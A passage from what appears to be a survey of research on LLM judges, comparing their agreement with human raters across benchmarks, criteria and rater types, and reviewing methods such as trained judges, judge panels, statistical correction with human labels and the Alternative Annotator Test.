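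These kappas aren't comparable with the practitioners' own agreement, a much lower Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36. The judges were compared with verdicts shared by at least two-thirds of practitioners, which apparently leaves out the most disputed criteria. The practitioners' alpha is also low partly because they passed so many criteria, about 91% if we infer the share from the alpha and their 89.8% raw agreement.

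### What written criteria can repair

Giving a model the correct answer can make up for knowledge it lacks. On 13 school and textbook questions, all five models tested by Yeadon and colleagues gave full marks to an answer that human markers gave zero, usually because a wrong number looked plausible. When the models had the solution, this happened on only two questions.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, gave both physicians and LLM judges a reference answer to each question. The best LLM judge had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, close to the 0.709 for a physician compared with the others. Physicians declined to judge more often as questions got harder, but two of the strongest LLM judges gave a verdict on every answer, so a reference answer evidently doesn't ensure that an LLM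 judge will abstain when a question is too hard for it.

The reference also has to be right. Yeadon and colleagues made their false solutions with changes such as switching a sign or multiplying a number by ten. On five questions worth several marks, all five models then gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks. Real criteria contain errors too. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, checked the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, against clinical guidelines, which supported 881 and contradicted 28.

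Criteria can also include a professional standard, such as not diagnosing from vague symptoms, but they rarely specify exactly how much is enough. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, the number of questions on which all five models wrongly gave zero rose from 9 to 12 when the models had the solution. Even without it, they had rejected 9.361 yards where the textbook's answer was 9.4, and a solution that gives only the number doesn't show how much rounding is acceptable. When Edgell and colleagues repeated their judgements, 41 of the 101 verdicts that changed were about where to draw the line between pass and fail, and another 21 came from ambiguous criteria.

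Reviews of medical judges show a similar pattern. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting facts from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports. Telling a judge which qualities to assess doesn't always bring its scores close to those of experts. In one study cited by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, GPT-4o rated counselling replies on five aspects of safety, and its scores correlated with experts' at only 0.48.

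Shared criteria don't reliably settle disagreements among experts. In HealthBench, physicians applying the same criteria disagreed on more than a fifth of cases. In *L2-Bench*, practitioners marking the experts' own reference answers found that they met only 81% of the criteria. Experts comparing web pages agreed much more often when they had checklists, but many of the checklist items were simple matters of fact.

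If two psychologists disagree about how much to tell an anxious patient, a written criterion can adopt only one of their views. A judge that follows it will agree more with one psychologist and less with the other. To find out how much criteria help, researchers could have the same experts assess the same answers with and without written criteria, and see whether the experts agree more with one another or only the judge becomes more consistent.

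## The same judges tried on many tasks

Most of the studies so far tested different judges against different people, so a larger gap on one task than on another could come from the testing rather than the task. Trying the same judges on many tasks removes the difference in judges. In the broadest such comparison, GPT-4o came close to the human ceiling when checking whether summaries stuck to the facts, but it agreed with people less often than chance would predict when rating the safety of conversations. Judges generally do best when they have something to check an answer against. How much people agree with each other does not reliably predict the size of the gap. Studies conflict on whether judges agree more with experts or with lay people.

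### GPT-4o against the human ceiling

Bavaresco and colleagues assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 published datasets with human judgements of over 70,000 items. They had 11 language models available in 2024 make the same judgements, mostly with the same instructions the people had received. The table covers every dataset with an estimated human ceiling. Scores are Cohen's kappa (κ) for categorical verdicts and Spearman's ρ for graded scores.

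| Task and dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | Human ceiling | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of recipes | ρ | 0.78 | 0.65 | −0.13 |
| Whether summaries stick to the facts (QAGS) | κ | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Quality of news summaries (NewsRoom) | ρ | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Chinese-to-English translation, 2020 | ρ | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Plausibility of replies in written dialogue | ρ | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
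| Plausibility of replies in phone calls | ρ | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| English-to-German translation, 2020 | ρ | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Chat replies, graded (Topical Chat) | ρ | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Chat replies, graded (Persona Chat) | ρ | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | κ | −0.24 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Chat replies, categories (Topical Chat) | κ | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-350, crowd) | κ | −0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
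| Whether reasoning is logically valid | κ | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Chat replies, categories (Persona Chat) | κ | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

This ranking of tasks is only rough, because a shortfall in κ isn't comparable with one in ρ. But chat replies rank near the bottom on both measures, and fact-checking and rating summaries rank near the top.

Some of the shortfalls may not be real, because each ceiling compares a person's scores with an average that includes them, which raises the ceiling. If the three professionals who rated each English-to-German translation were equally reliable, a ceiling of 0.81 implies that one professional's scores would correlate at about 0.56 with the average of the other two. GPT-4o's scores would correlate at about 0.59 with an average of two professionals, so it may have rated these translations as well as one professional did. The problem hardly affects the safety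 datasets, where dozens of people rated each conversation.

The categorical result for Topical Chat is especially fragile. It averages two questions about only 60 items, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.57 while GPT-4o scored 0.05. If people gave nearly all the replies the same label on one question, a few verdicts could change kappa greatly.

### Safety, refusals and prompting tricks

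Safety tasks had some of the lowest scores, partly because models sometimes refused to answer. When a model refused or gave no usable answer, Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random judgement so that every model had the same number. On Medical-safety, a dataset of health questions and answers, only 35% of GPT-4o's judgements were usable. Random judgements pull kappa towards zero. At that rate, a judge with a true kappa of 0.6 would score only about 0.2, while GPT-4o scored 0.01.

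Refusals can't be the whole explanation, though. Llama 3.1 70B gave usable answers 96% of the time on the same dataset and scored −0.03. On DICES, GPT-4o answered every question. Bavaresco and colleagues point out that models there tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe". But a judge that called every conversation unsafe would have a kappa of zero, not −0.24. The models may have answered "unsure" about the conversations that people found unsafe, or the labels may have been matched incorrectly, but the published scores don't show which.

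Bavaresco and colleagues also tried several common ways of improving a judge's instructions. One of these, asking models to reason step by step, had mixed effects. One dataset pairs an answer that follows an instruction with one designed to look better without following it. On that dataset, reasoning raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.58 to 0.67, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.46 to 0.92. But GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.29 on one set of verdicts about solutions to maths problems.

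On three datasets where models did badly, the researchers also reworded the instructions and added four to six examples, but neither change helped consistently. With the DICES expert labels, a fuller explanation of safety lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score from −0.13 to −0.36, and examples lowered it to −0.22. Reasoning can help a judge notice something it overlooked in an answer, but a judge can't work out by reasoning where a particular group of people draws the line between safe and unsafe, and a handful of examples may be too few to show it.

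### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The JUDGE-BENCH models are now old. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, released between April 2024 and March 2026, on three benchmarks. MT-Bench contains people's preferences between chatbot answers, JudgeBench has 350 items labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but their kappas were 0.38 to 0.51, which is 34 to 41 points lower. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can explain less than half of this gap. With two equally common verdicts, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, a drop of 15 points. Most of the rest probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

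The low kappas that Norman and colleagues found partly reflect how judges handle answers that people find equally good. Suppose people call a quarter of pairs a tie, and a judge never does. If the judge matches people on 85% of the other pairs, it matches them on 0.85 × 0.75 = 64% of all pairs. Chance agreement would be 37.5%, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or about 0.42, which is within the range they found.

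The table shows kappas for six of the judges, with their ranks among the 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 (7) | 0.61 (9) | 0.88 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 (8) | 0.31 (18) | 0.75 (18) |
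| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |

The abstract reports that judges moved by up to 14 places between benchmarks, but in the detailed results Llama 3.3 70B ranks 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Such large moves happen partly because the judges are so close on MT-Bench, where only 0.035 separates the fifth from the seventeenth.

Even so, the rankings are more stable between some benchmarks than others. The Spearman correlation, calculated from the published kappas, is 0.89 between the JudgeBench and RewardBench rankings, but only 0.51 between the MT-Bench ranking and each of the other two. Skill at picking a known better answer seems to carry over from one benchmark to another, but it is a much weaker guide to how well a judge predicts people's preferences.

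The same split appears across successive OpenAI models. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but barely changed on MT-Bench, where it was 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46. Norman and colleagues had turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that normally use it, so those models might judge better in ordinary use.

### One set of answers, three criteria

Benchmarks differ in their questions, answers and raters, any of which could explain why judges do better on some than on others. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) kept all of these the same and varied only the criterion. They used 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored each answer for task quality, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations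 (made-up content). Task quality covers requirements that a rater can check, while the researchers class the other two criteria as subjective. The table gives average Pearson correlations between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Two people | A judge and a person | Two judges | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 58% |
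| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 66% |

The contrast held in each of the three subject areas, with shares of 85% to 92% for task quality and 49% to 66% for the other two criteria. On every criterion, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes.

The "geometry" in the title is a way of picturing these correlations. If one subtracts the average from a rater's scores, the resulting list of numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. The angle θ between two raters' arrows is given by

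cos θ = r

where r is their Pearson correlation. Raters in perfect agreement are 0° apart, and unrelated ones are 90° apart. To compare judges fairly with people, Mukherjee and colleagues held out one person at a time and measured both that person and each judge against the average of the other two. On task quality, the judges were 60.7° from that average and the held-out person 56.4°. The judges were further from people on linguistic acceptability (75.4° against 64.4°) and on hallucinations (73.1° against 63.8°).

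Averaging several judges removes their individual noise, but it leaves whatever error they share.

| Criterion | One judge | Average of five judges | Estimated limit with more judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |

On task quality, the average of five judges was closer to the other two people than the held-out person was. On the subjective criteria, Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of similar judges would come as close as the held-out person. For hallucinations, however, the estimated limit falls short by less than one degree, and it is extrapolated from only five judges.

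The result rests on a single checkable criterion, and the division between checkable and subjective criteria is debatable. Whether an answer contains made-up facts is in principle a factual question, yet people agreed on it no better than on language. Whether raters can find the right answer may matter more than whether one exists. In QAGS, where GPT-4o nearly reached the ceiling, raters can check a summary using only the source article.

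### Experts or lay people?

Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model's graded scores matched non-experts' ratings better than experts'. But the two groups rated different things. In the datasets clearly marked as non-expert, people rated news summaries and the plausibility of replies, while the experts rated reasoning, chat replies and translations. GPT-4o's published scores average about 0.65 on the non-expert datasets and 0.45 on the expert ones. Within the expert datasets they range from 0.17 to 0.82, so the choice of tasks could easily have produced the difference. The only dataset they split by type of rater, DICES-350, shows almost no difference, with a GPT-4o kappa of −0.20 for experts and −0.22 for crowdworkers.

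Studies in which both panels rated the same items avoid this problem, but they conflict too. On the SummEval news summaries, Narayanan found that the judge's scores tracked the experts' ratings but not the crowd's, and Haldar and colleagues found much the same on three of four qualities. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, estimated each summary's overall quality from the scores of seven open models. These estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with estimates from the experts alone, but 0.41 with estimates from experts and crowdworkers together. All three studies used the same human ratings, so they count as one piece of evidence about people.

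*What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports a similar result for emotional support. Raters assessed chatbot replies to Reddit users in distress for three groups of defined behaviours: soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's version of events. Two LLM judges had weighted kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of two clinically trained raters, but only 0.30 to 0.42 with the average of about three lay raters.

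Noise in the lay ratings explains part of that difference. On endorsement, individual lay raters' scores had a reliability of 0.08. By the Spearman–Brown formula, even a perfect evaluator would correlate at about 0.46 with an average of three such ratings, and the judges reached 0.34 and 0.40. On soothing, a perfect evaluator would reach about 0.73, but the judges reached 0.40 and 0.42, so noise doesn't fully explain their lower correlations there.

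Two other studies point the opposite way. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. Three open models, acting as judges, agreed with the crowd's majority on 47% to 54% of pairs and with the experts' majority on 43% to 47%. When Jha included pairs on which a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers, the difference shrank to between 2 and 4 points, and for two of the three judges it could have been due to chance. Szymanski and colleagues found a larger difference when GPT-4 judged advice on diet and mental health, agreeing more with lay users than with dietitians and psychologists.

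| Items | What raters did | Judges were closer to |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | Scored four defined qualities | Experts |
| Emotional support | Rated defined behaviours | Experts |
| Conversation safety (DICES-350) | Chose safe, unsafe or unsure | Neither |
| Chatbot answers (MultiPref) | Chose the better answer | Crowdworkers |
| Diet and mental-health advice | Chose the better answer | Lay users |

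The kind of judgement may explain the difference. When raters score defined qualities, trained people and models may both follow the definitions, but when raters only choose the better answer, experts may apply unwritten professional standards. This fits the translation results of Freitag and colleagues, who found that some metrics agreed more with professionals who marked defined errors than with crowdworkers. But the explanation was formed after seeing the results, and the studies also differ in subject, judges and noise. A direct test would have the same two panels make both kinds of judgement.

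The choice of panel can matter even when it doesn't change how systems rank. Experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the MultiPref pairs where each panel was unanimous, but both panels ranked the six chatbots in the same order. Jha estimates that with 20 chatbots spread over the same range of scores, at least one would almost certainly change places.

### What predicts a small gap

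The best-supported predictor of agreement between automatic judges and people is whether the judge can check the criterion. Mukherjee and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence, because they compared criteria on the same answers. Yeadon and colleagues in physics and Edgell and colleagues in language teaching found supporting evidence, since their judges agreed better with people when given a correct solution or a reference answer.

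Even when a task has a right answer, a model judge can disagree with humans if it can't work that answer out. On whether a piece of reasoning was logically valid, JUDGE-BENCH reports a human ceiling of 1.00 and a GPT-4o score of 0.42. The gains on JudgeBench since then suggest that newer models would do better on such tasks, but nobody in these studies tested them on the same logic problems.

Across the eight sets of graded scores in JUDGE-BENCH that have a ceiling, agreement among people (Krippendorff's alpha) has a rank correlation of about 0.71 with GPT-4o's score, but almost none (−0.07) with its shortfall from the ceiling. When people agree more, a judge's score tends to be higher, but so does the ceiling. This is weak evidence either way, because there are only eight sets and the flaw in the ceilings distorts the shortfalls.

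Mukherjee and colleagues propose predicting which criteria will cause trouble from the human ratings alone. Their measure estimates how many independent directions the people's ratings vary in:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²)

where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. It was about 2.1 for task quality and 2.4 for the subjective criteria. But if three raters use the scale equally widely and every pair correlates at r, the formula reduces to 3 / (1 + 2r²). The correlations in the study, 0.47 and 0.36, then give 2.1 and 2.4, so the measure is essentially another way of expressing how well people agree. Among the subjective criteria, it had no relation to the judges' distance from people.

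People can also agree almost perfectly with each other when automatic judges' scores match theirs poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019. The correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.97, but the scores from two small open judge models correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34. Stronger judges might have done much better, and 0.97 is unusually high agreement for scores from 0 to 100.

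Cong and colleagues tested whether people and judges find the same things hard to score. They fitted a statistical model that accounts for a summary's quality, each rater's strictness and the difficulty of each criterion, then measured how far the actual ratings were from the model's predictions. A large distance means raters were erratic on that item. The Spearman correlation between the experts' and the larger judges' distances was only 0.09, so items that people score steadily are not necessarily safe to leave to a judge. In the main comparison, with all the human raters and 17 judges, the judges were erratic more often than people when scoring factual consistency and less often when scoring coherence.

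Bavaresco and colleagues also report that all their models agreed more closely with people when judging human-written text than machine-written text. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between experts and non-experts, because the two kinds of text come from different datasets with different tasks.

A judge's agreement with people can vary widely even on the same task. JUDGE-BENCH has ratings of English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from both 2020 and 2023. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.63 on the 2020 translations to 0.22 on the 2023 ones for English-to-German, and from 0.54 to 0.17 for Chinese-to-English. The later translations probably differed less in quality, and the rating scale had changed from 0–6 to 0–100. There is no human ceiling for 2023, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the judge and how much from noisier human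 scores.

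## General methods for reducing or correcting the gap

To address a gap between an evaluator and people, developers can change the evaluator so that it agrees with people more often, or keep it and use some human labels to correct its results. Some changes, such as AlpacaEval's length control or the learned metrics for translation, suit only one task. Four others are more general: training a judge, having it reason before giving a verdict, combining several judges, and splitting a verdict into criteria. Each has helped on some tasks and failed on others. Correction works on any task where people can label a random sample of outputs, but it reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half when the judge is no better than the model it is judging.

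### Judges trained to judge

A fine-tuned judge is an LLM trained further on example judgements. *Beyond Scores* names two, Prometheus and Themis. An earlier one, *JudgeLM* (2023), was trained on 100,000 judgements written by GPT-4, at a cost of about $4,000. Such judgements are much cheaper than human ones, but they train the judge to agree with GPT-4, which helps only where GPT-4 agrees with people.

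*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared two small fine-tuned judges with an ordinary model of the same size. The table shows how unstable their verdicts on pairs of answers were, so lower is better.

| Kind of task | Ordinary model (Qwen2.5-3B) | M-Prometheus-3B | JudgeLRM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Following precise instructions | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
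| Mathematics | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Safety | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Staying on topic | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

M-Prometheus was more stable on every kind of task, while JudgeLRM improved on two kinds and got worse on two others. A stable judge doesn't necessarily agree with people, though.

Trained judges have had mixed results predicting human preferences outside their training data. The *LitBench* judge did much worse on AI-written stories than on Reddit ones, while the reward model trained on expert writers' edits also worked on unrelated datasets. A developer can't tell which result to expect on a new task without collecting some human judgements for it.

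### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking an LLM judge to reason step by step seems to make little difference on average. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) checked whether 18 LLMs could stand in for a human rater on 20 datasets, using a test explained below. The LLMs passed in 37.3% of 201 model-dataset combinations with plain instructions and 35.3% with step-by-step reasoning.

More reasoning by LLM judges doesn't help much. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had judges classify answers by accuracy. They were right 96.5% of the time at the default level of reasoning and 96.4% at a low level. On ambiguous cases, where more reasoning might have helped, they were right 64.2% of the time at the default level and 64.5% at the low level.

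In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) ran five current automatic judges on HealthBench. With the official prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, the judges had a macro-F1 of 0.619 against the physicians' majority verdict. With a prompt containing only the benchmark's guidelines, they scored 0.062 higher. The two prompts also differ in other ways, so asking for an explanation may not be what lowered the score.

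### Panels of judges

If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same errors. Real judges fall somewhere in between, as Mukherjee and colleagues found when they averaged five judges and were left with an error that all five shared.

A very cheap panel can be made by asking one LLM the same question in three ways and taking the majority verdict. In Omar and colleagues' study, this raised the pass rate from 37.3% to 41.3%, the highest of the methods they tried on every model. The gain was small, eight more passes out of 201, but it didn't depend on tuning for any one dataset.

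Disagreement within a panel might also reveal which instructions are unclear. Han and Kim split each set of instructions into clauses, found the clauses their five judges disagreed on most, and had an LLM rewrite them without human labels. On the SummEval news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646. Their agreement with the experts (Kendall's τ) hardly changed, moving by −0.007, and the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 0.02.

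Rewriting randomly chosen clauses instead gave slightly better agreement with people on all three datasets tested, though the differences could be due to chance. The rewriting had apparently led the judges to interpret the instructions the same way, but nothing ensured that they interpreted them as the experts did.

### Splitting a verdict into criteria

A judge can also answer several narrow questions instead of one broad one. *DecompEval* (2023), an early example, has the judge answer a yes-or-no question about each sentence of a text, then use the answers as evidence for an overall verdict.

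Whether a judge should split the chatbot's answer or the reference answer into claims depends on what people care about. Suppose someone asks which countries border Andorra, the reference answer is "France and Spain", and the chatbot mentions only France. Splitting the chatbot's answer gives a single true claim, while splitting the reference gives two claims and shows that the chatbot missed one.

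*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared these methods, giving each the same reference and equally detailed instructions. On ASQA, a dataset where completeness matters, splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than giving one overall verdict. Splitting the chatbot's answer was less accurate than the overall verdict for every judge, but Zhang had constructed the ASQA labels from the references. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled personally and less strictly, splitting the chatbot's answer was slightly more accurate than the overall verdict.

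*SESSE* (2026) derives narrow questions from a judge's past errors. On RewardBench, it did about as well as asking a capable judge to reason and give an overall verdict, but needed about 282 LLM calls per example. Developers also have to rebuild the questions for a new judge or subject.

Splitting the evaluation into criteria worked better in a test on legal questions described in *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model. An ordinary automatic judge's scores correlated at only 0.35 with those of four legal experts. Most of the gap closed when the judge drew separate criteria for each question from a model answer.

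Much of that gain may come from the expert knowledge in the model answers. Han and Kim's judges had no such help, and clearer criteria did not make them agree more with people. Zhang's results on ASQA show that the split itself can also matter, but a developer needs human labels to find out which split matches people's judgement.

### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools that millions of teachers use. It runs LLM judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or excessive praise, and flag responses for analysts to review. Failures are rare, so even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. If one response in 1,000 has a fault and a judge wrongly flags 1% of the others, fewer than one flag in ten is correct.

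*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company changed 21 of these judges. One change is that most of them now assess a response up to three, four or five times and flag it only if every run finds a failure. If a judge wrongly flags a good response 10% of the time at random, all three of three runs will do so only 0.1% of the time. But a judge that catches a real fault 95% of the time will catch it in all three runs only 86% of the time. Repetition also doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

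Second, the team chose the best model for each kind of failure. Third, it rewrote the instructions so that judges would flag only clear failures. For 11 of the 21, it also simplified checklists on which any one item could trigger a flag. With a 20-item checklist of this kind, a judge that wrongly fails each item 1% of the time will flag 18% of good responses. Splitting a verdict into criteria can therefore make a judge worse if one failed criterion is enough for a flag.

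The team tested the judges on 2,482 invented cases, and on another 570 that contained obvious, severe failures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, by judge | 73% to 100% | 100% |

The new judges raised far fewer false alarms and found more real failures. However, the team chose its settings using these same cases, so the judges may do worse on new ones. The team also checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. Nobody measured how many moderate failures the stricter standard now misses, and the team can't tell how much each of the three changes contributed.

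Another five judges, which check whether a response follows all its instructions, still flagged 2% to 21% of cases. Rohlfs and colleagues think fixed criteria can't cover instructions that differ from one conversation to the next.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses human labels to measure an automatic judge's bias. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. People and the judge then both assess another 200, chosen at random, and the difference between their pass rates on those 200 is an estimate of the judge's bias.

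| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 128 | 28 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 40 |

On these 200, the judge passes 78% and people pass 66%, so the judge is too generous by 12 percentage points. Subtracting this from its result on the 10,000 gives the estimate:

0.80 − (0.78 − 0.66) = 0.68

The people's 66% is already an unbiased estimate, so the judge is worth using only if it makes the result more precise. The variance of the corrected estimate is

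Var(judge) / N + Var(judge − people) / n

where N is 10,000 and n is 200. The first term is 0.80 × 0.20 / 10,000, or 0.000016. For the second, the judge and people differ on 14% + 2% = 16% of outputs, and the average difference is 0.12, so the variance of the difference is 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456. Dividing by 200 gives 0.000728, for a total of 0.000744.

With the 200 human labels alone, the variance would be 0.66 × 0.34 / 200 = 0.001122, or 1.51 times that of the corrected estimate. The corrected estimate is therefore as precise as one from about 300 human labels. Its standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 3.3 for the human labels alone. The judge's uncorrected estimate of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 points, but it is probably about 12 points too high.

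A refinement gives the judge less weight when its verdicts match people's less well. With the best weight, 0.72 in this example, the estimate is 67.4% and the 200 labels are worth about 330. If there are far more outputs than labels, the best possible multiplier is

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Here r is 0.64 and the multiplier is 1.69.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach that uses the judge's error rates. In the example, the judge passes 97% of good outputs and 41% of bad ones, so a system with a true success rate of 70% would receive the observed pass rate of 80%. This 70% estimate differs from the other method's 68% because both methods rely on the same 200 labels, which are a noisy sample.

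### A limit on the savings

Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the formula, r² is then at most one half, so the multiplier is at most 2, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

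Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge grades the model's answers against its own, which are also 90% correct. The judge will then misgrade 10% of them. At best, all these errors are correct answers marked wrong, which makes r² 0.44 and the multiplier 1.8. If half the errors are wrong answers marked correct, r² is only 0.20 and the multiplier is about 1.25. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so even a few grading errors can hide them.

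In tests on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than half, and only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. Developers of the strongest models therefore have the least to gain.

A judge's scores can need correction even when its agreement with the truth is high. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge marks both models against its own answers, A scores 95, because it shares 15 of the judge's errors, and B scores 85, because it shares only five. The judge marks 80% of each model's answers correctly, but it ranks A above B even though B got 10 more questions right.

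### Which translation metrics save the most labels

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested this kind of correction on six sets of human translation ratings from WMT22 to WMT24. They repeatedly drew between 20 and 200 rated passages, added automatic scores for 800 more, and estimated the quality difference between two systems. They could then compare each estimate with the difference in the full set of ratings.

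A 95% confidence interval should contain the true difference 95% of the time. Intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, an LLM judge, contained it about 30% of the time. Intervals based on both GEMBA's scores and human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time, and were narrower than intervals based on human ratings alone. BLEU, an older formula, also narrowed the intervals, but MetricX, a learned metric, narrowed them much more.

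The share of human ratings a metric saves is about r², where r is the correlation between the metric's score differences and people's score differences for two systems on the same passage. A correlation of 0.63 saves about 40% of the ratings, while a correlation of 0.3 saves 9%.

Ranking metrics by how many human ratings they save gives a different order from the usual system-level measures. A metric that gives one system a constant bonus can rank systems wrongly, but it saves as many ratings as it would without the bonus, because the bonus can be measured from the human ratings. Even a metric whose scores fall when people's scores rise can save ratings. Noise in the scores of single passages is harder to correct. A developer who plans to collect some human ratings should therefore choose a metric for its item-level agreement with people, even if the aim is to rank systems.

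With few human ratings, the standard significance test can be overconfident. Gao, Sicilia and Shi propose an alternative that works better with small samples.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether an LLM can replace human raters. Like the matched human baseline in the software studies, the test compares the LLM and each human rater with the rest of the panel.

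1. At least three people label 50 to 100 items, and the LLM labels the same ones.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher measures how well that person's label matches the other people's, and how well the LLM's does. With categories, this is the share of the others who chose the same label.
3. The researcher counts how often the LLM did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
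4. The researcher subtracts an allowance from the person's share, because LLM labels cost less. The allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. If the LLM's share is still significantly higher, it beats that person.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of them.

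An LLM can pass the test while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. Suppose that on 100 items the LLM matches the other annotators better than a person does on 15, the person does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the LLM scores 0.80 and the person scores 0.85. The allowance for experts lowers the person's score to 0.65, and the LLM wins clearly (p = 0.007). The allowance for crowdworkers lowers it to only 0.75, and the LLM's lead could be due to chance (p = 0.20).

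The table shows how many LLMs from 2024 passed with plain instructions. Only four of the six could process images.

| Task | People | LLMs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
| Opinions on aspects of restaurants | 10 crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
| How climate articles frame the issue | 4 skilled annotators | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled annotators | 2 of 4 |
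| How two words are related | 8 crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled annotators | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

The LLMs did best at classifying what a text says and worst at judging the quality of AI output, which is what LLM judges are used for. With other prompting methods, at least one LLM passed on SummEval too, so MT-Bench was the only dataset where none passed.

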